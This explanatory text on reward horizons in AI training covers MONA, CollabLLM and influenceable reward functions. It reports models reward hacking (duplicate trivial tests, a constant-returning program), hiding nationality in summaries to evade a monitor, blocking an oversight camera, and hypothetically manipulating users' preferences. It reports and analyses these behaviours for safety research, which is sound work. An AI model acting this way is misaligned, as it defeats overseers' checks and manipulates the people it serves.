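Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method at Google DeepMind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It applies to tasks with several steps, where ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with its own reward and all the rewards that follow:

ordinary credit for step 1 = reward 1 + reward 2 + reward 3 + …

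MONA leaves out the later rewards and adds the overseer's opinion of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task:

MONA credit for step 1 = reward 1 + approval 1

A model trained on immediate ratings can still learn to plan ahead, but only by taking steps whose usefulness the overseer can see. If its first step makes the second one easier in a way the overseer can't see, the model gets no extra reward for that.

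The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which at least two steps combine to earn an undeserved reward. Farquhar and colleagues state that it cannot prevent sycophancy, which takes only one response, so their argument does not justify thumbs-up ratings. InstructGPT's single-response training was already myopic, and its weakness was the limits on what raters could judge.

### Ten copies of one test

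In the main experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. Another copy of the model graded whether the tests were valid and correct, but was not instructed to check whether they covered the whole problem. The code's reward was the share of those tests it passed, minus a penalty for length. The researchers used 649 problems for training and kept 500 for evaluation.

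After about 500 training steps, the model trained the ordinary way was cheating openly. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The tests were correct, and the program passed them all. Later in training, the model settled on repeating one test and writing a program that returned a constant.

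Invented numbers show why. The test score counts for a tenth as much as the code score, as it did in the experiment.

| First step | Weighted test score | Later code score | Ordinary credit | MONA credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied tests | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Ten copies of an easy test | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.08 |

Ordinary training favors the copies because they make the second step easier, while MONA slightly favors the varied tests. In the experiment, which ran each method ten times, the MONA-trained model earned a lower measured reward than the other model but wrote better programs, as judged by tests that neither model had seen.

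The result depends partly on the grader. Under its written instructions, ten copies of a correct test deserve full marks, so MONA training would not favor either row over the other. David Lindner, one of the researchers, said in a podcast interview (Filan, 2025) that the grader probably gave more thorough tests higher scores anyway, and that this was probably the main reason the trivial tests did not appear. The team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. Lindner considers the grader realistic, since a person would also find ten identical tests odd. That is reasonable, but it means that MONA removed the incentive to cheat and the good tests probably came from the grader's preference for thoroughness.

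Two other choices made cheating more attractive. The length penalty typically took between 0.2 and 1 point off a program's score, as much as the program could gain by passing tests, so tests that a very short program could pass were especially valuable. The researchers also told the model that it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect solutions, because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve. Without that instruction, the model still learned to cheat under ordinary training. With MONA it did not cheat, but it also learned nothing new.

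### Hidden nationality and a blocked camera

In a second experiment, the model summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. By design, nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. The reward was +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

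The model trained the ordinary way scored higher than that. It had learned to describe English applicants more negatively than Welsh ones with the same finances, and it later used those descriptions to decide whom to reject. The MONA-trained model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its decisions.

Farquhar and colleagues present this as a model learning to evade a monitor, but in one run they accidentally reversed the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward. The model still hid the nationality in the tone of the summary. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality. The experiment still shows that later rewards can teach a model to pass itself hidden information, whether or not anyone is monitoring for it.

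The researchers then replaced the overseer's opinion of each summary with the outcome of a decision that a frozen copy of the model made after reading it. The cheating returned, because the summaries could sway the frozen copy. Farquhar and colleagues regard this as a warning about hindsight feedback, including the simulated hindsight of Liang and colleagues. However, the outcome in this experiment was a bad measure, since it rewarded discrimination. The failure is therefore weaker evidence about outcomes that people want, such as a television with the promised resolution.

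A third experiment used a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. Agents trained with a longer horizon learned to block it. When training started from an agent that always blocked the camera, MONA made it stop. This is good evidence that MONA changes the agent's incentives and doesn't only keep it from discovering the trick.

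### What a limited overseer costs

Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA will nearly always earn less measured reward than ordinary training. Their example is Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought it was a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. Filan doubts this is the best example, because commentators found the move strange but soon began to understand it.

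A model trained on immediate ratings can still outperform the expert who rates it. If each action's rating equals the result the expert would get by taking over afterwards, then picking the highest-rated action does at least as well as the expert, because the expert's own choice is among the options. It does better whenever the expert would have chosen wrongly. This requires the expert to judge accurately the situation each action leads to, which is often easier than finding the best action.

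In January 2025, the researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, such as Gemini 1.5, because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' reward hacking. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists the method among possible defenses but notes that a very capable model could still exploit the approval it is trained on.

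The only substantial follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), examines what happens when the overseer is itself a trained model. It compares new runs of the camera game with data the original team released.

| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

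The last row comes from the best run with a learned overseer. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat. The learned overseer scored each action by the predicted chance of intended behavior minus the predicted chance of cheating, so somebody had to label the cheating first. MONA is appealing because it should work when nobody can recognize cheating, and this experiment could not have tested that even if the agent had performed well.

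### When the overseer's forecast is wrong

Richard Ngo objected to short-sighted training in 2020 because an overseer's approval includes a prediction, which can be wrong. If the overseer likes an imagined future result and misses what is wrong with it, training rewards the first step toward that result. Lindner concedes that this can happen but thinks a model is unlikely to learn such plans, since it would have to find first steps that look good for the wrong reason.

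In the interview, Filan points out that the danger arises at an intermediate level of foresight, when the overseer can tell that an action leads to a high score but not how. An overseer who cannot foresee the payoff from cheating will not reward the preparations for it, and one who understands the whole plan will reject it. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, the overseer of the loan model consults a prediction market. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict that the model's decisions will be accurate. The overseer would see only the favorable forecast and approve the summary.

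If raters use better forecasts of outcomes to improve their ratings, but the forecasts don't explain how those outcomes will come about, the raters can end up rewarding a strategy that an overseer would have refused.

### Satisfying people by changing them

Rewarding a model for a person's later opinion carries a different danger, because the model can influence that opinion. In an example from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for fast food. The developer has trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction. Constant reminders annoy her, so the assistant learns to soothe her worries about her health instead. She goes back to fast food and is truly content. If she were surveyed a year later, her answers would count as a success, although the outcome would have horrified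 her at the start.

The paper's second example has numbers. Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, and the first one costs the system 100 points. But it turns him into a believer, and each one after that earns 100 points. If doing nothing earns 0, the total after n steps is

−100 + 100 × (n − 1) = 100 × (n − 2)

The system loses by influencing Bob if it looks one step ahead, breaks even if it looks two steps ahead, and gains if it looks three or more. If the reward is Bob's final opinion of everything that happened, the system gains even sooner, after a single exposure, because Bob's earlier objection doesn't count toward the reward.

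The paper proves a more general version for simple cases in which a person can change once, permanently. If the changed person would give higher rewards on average than the system could ever earn from the original one, the best policy over a long enough horizon is always to change the person. Any reward lost in making the change is lost only once, while the gain keeps accumulating.

This argument assumes ideal optimization and uses chosen numbers, and the paper does not train a model on people's later opinions. The simulated patients who felt free after skipping a dose and then praised the chatbot provide some experimental support, though the chatbot changed their decision more than their values. Training on retention carries a similar risk. In practice, survey answers are hard to trace back to particular replies, which might keep a model from learning slow manipulation but would also keep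 it from learning kinds of help that take time.

The paper also does not recommend short horizons in general. Clickbait can benefit a recommendation system that counts only the next click, but hurt it over a longer period as users stop trusting the recommendations. According to the paper, avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. Ratings given right after reading can also be influenced.

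The paper compares eight possible objectives and finds faults in all of them. Judging everything by a person's original preferences prevents the system from gaining by changing Alice's mind in the way described, but it can also hold people to views they have good reason to abandon. The most cautious objective allows only policies that every version of the person would consider at least as good as having no system. In Bob's case, the only such policy is to do nothing. This rule could forbid much of what people use a tutor or therapy chatbot for.

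### Rewarding the rest of the conversation

The case for a longer horizon is strongest when the best next response looks unhelpful by itself. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One model writes a complete function at once but makes assumptions about what the user wants, and the final program is wrong. Another asks a few questions first. A language model grading helpfulness rated the complete function higher. Both replies scored zero on task success, since one was wrong and the other contained no program. Only a reward that included the following turns scored the questions clearly higher.

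To calculate this reward, the researchers continue each conversation for a few turns with GPT-4o-mini playing a user who has a particular goal. They score the result as follows:

task success − length penalty + interactivity

Task success compares the final product with a reference answer. The penalty, at most 1 point, grows with the amount of text the user has to read and write. Another language model scores interactivity from 0 to 1. The response's reward is the average score of the simulated conversations that follow it.

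The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on three kinds of conversation. The table compares the trained version that scored highest on interactivity with the original model and with the original model prompted to ask clarifying questions.

| Measure | Original | Told to ask | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the intended document | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs passing their tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
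| Correct mathematics answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity when editing documents | 46 | 62 | 92 |

Wu and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 18.5% in task performance, but the starting scores were low. In mathematics, the trained model answered eight more questions correctly out of 200 than the prompted model. Interactivity improved far more, and training had rewarded it directly using a model's ratings.

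The trained model partly learned when to ask. On a separate set of questions about short texts, it asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16%. But it answered 72% of the clear questions directly, down from 90%.

The user study is more persuasive because it used real people. Wu and colleagues had 201 paid participants write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three models, over at least eight turns. Participants who used the trained model reported 17.6% higher satisfaction than those who used the original, and finished 10.4% sooner. They rated 57% of the documents written with the trained model as very good, compared with 39% for the original. Between the sixth and ninth turns, ratings of the original model fell while ratings of the trained model rose. One participant complained that the original had agreed with nearly everything, and another complained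 that the trained model had asked for information they had already given.

The time saved is a real outcome, but the other measures are immediate ratings, given at the end of a roughly half-hour session. Nobody checked whether readers liked the blog posts or whether participants would have used the personal statements. The study therefore supports extending the horizon from one reply to one conversation, but it provides no evidence about effects over months, which are what matter in Alice's case.

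It also doesn't show that simulation is better than approval. On document editing, the researchers' method did better than three immediate rewards, which measured the reply's helpfulness, task success so far, and task success so far combined with efficiency and interactivity. None used an overseer's judgment of how useful the reply would be for the rest of the conversation, which is what MONA's approval is for. A competent overseer could see that asking about the user's needs is a sensible way to begin. Nobody seems to have compared simulation and approval on the same conversations.

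### Who predicts, and what the model can influence

The two sides disagree less about looking ahead than about who should do it. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to construct approval, roughly from the safest to the riskiest:

1. The overseer predicts how the task would go if the overseer finished it.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the model continues.
3. The overseer relies on a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market.
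4. The overseer actually finishes the task in a simulation, and the result counts.
5. The model finishes the task in a simulation.
6. The model finishes the task in the real world, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

They used the second method in their main experiments. CollabLLM is close to the fifth, because the model being trained also writes the later replies in the simulated conversation. The model could in principle learn to write early replies that make the simulated user easier to please later. The comparison with a reference answer limits this, since pleasing the simulated user doesn't make a wrong program pass its tests, but nothing similar limits the interactivity score.

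Both sides also try to prevent the model from influencing its own evaluation. MONA ignores rewards that the model could prepare for in earlier steps, and simulated hindsight hides the conversation from the simulator. However, a model can still mislead MONA's overseer within a single step, or steer a simulated customer's decision in simulated hindsight.

Some newer proposals would use later information in a more limited way. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using long-term measures as constraints on training as well as rewards. If a model must not increase users' loneliness beyond some limit, it gains nothing by lowering the loneliness score further once it meets that limit, though it could still gain by changing how people answer the questions. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) predicts several user behaviors at different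 times instead of a single reaction. Developers can then see which behavior a model is exploiting and reward or penalize that behavior separately, if they can tell which behaviors are good for the user.

The risk of using a later measurement depends on what it measures. A chatbot cannot change whether a television has 8K resolution, so checking the product after the sale leaves it little to manipulate except the customer's choice of what to buy. Asking whether the customer is happy with life a year later leaves much more room for manipulation, because the chatbot may have spent that year influencing the customer.
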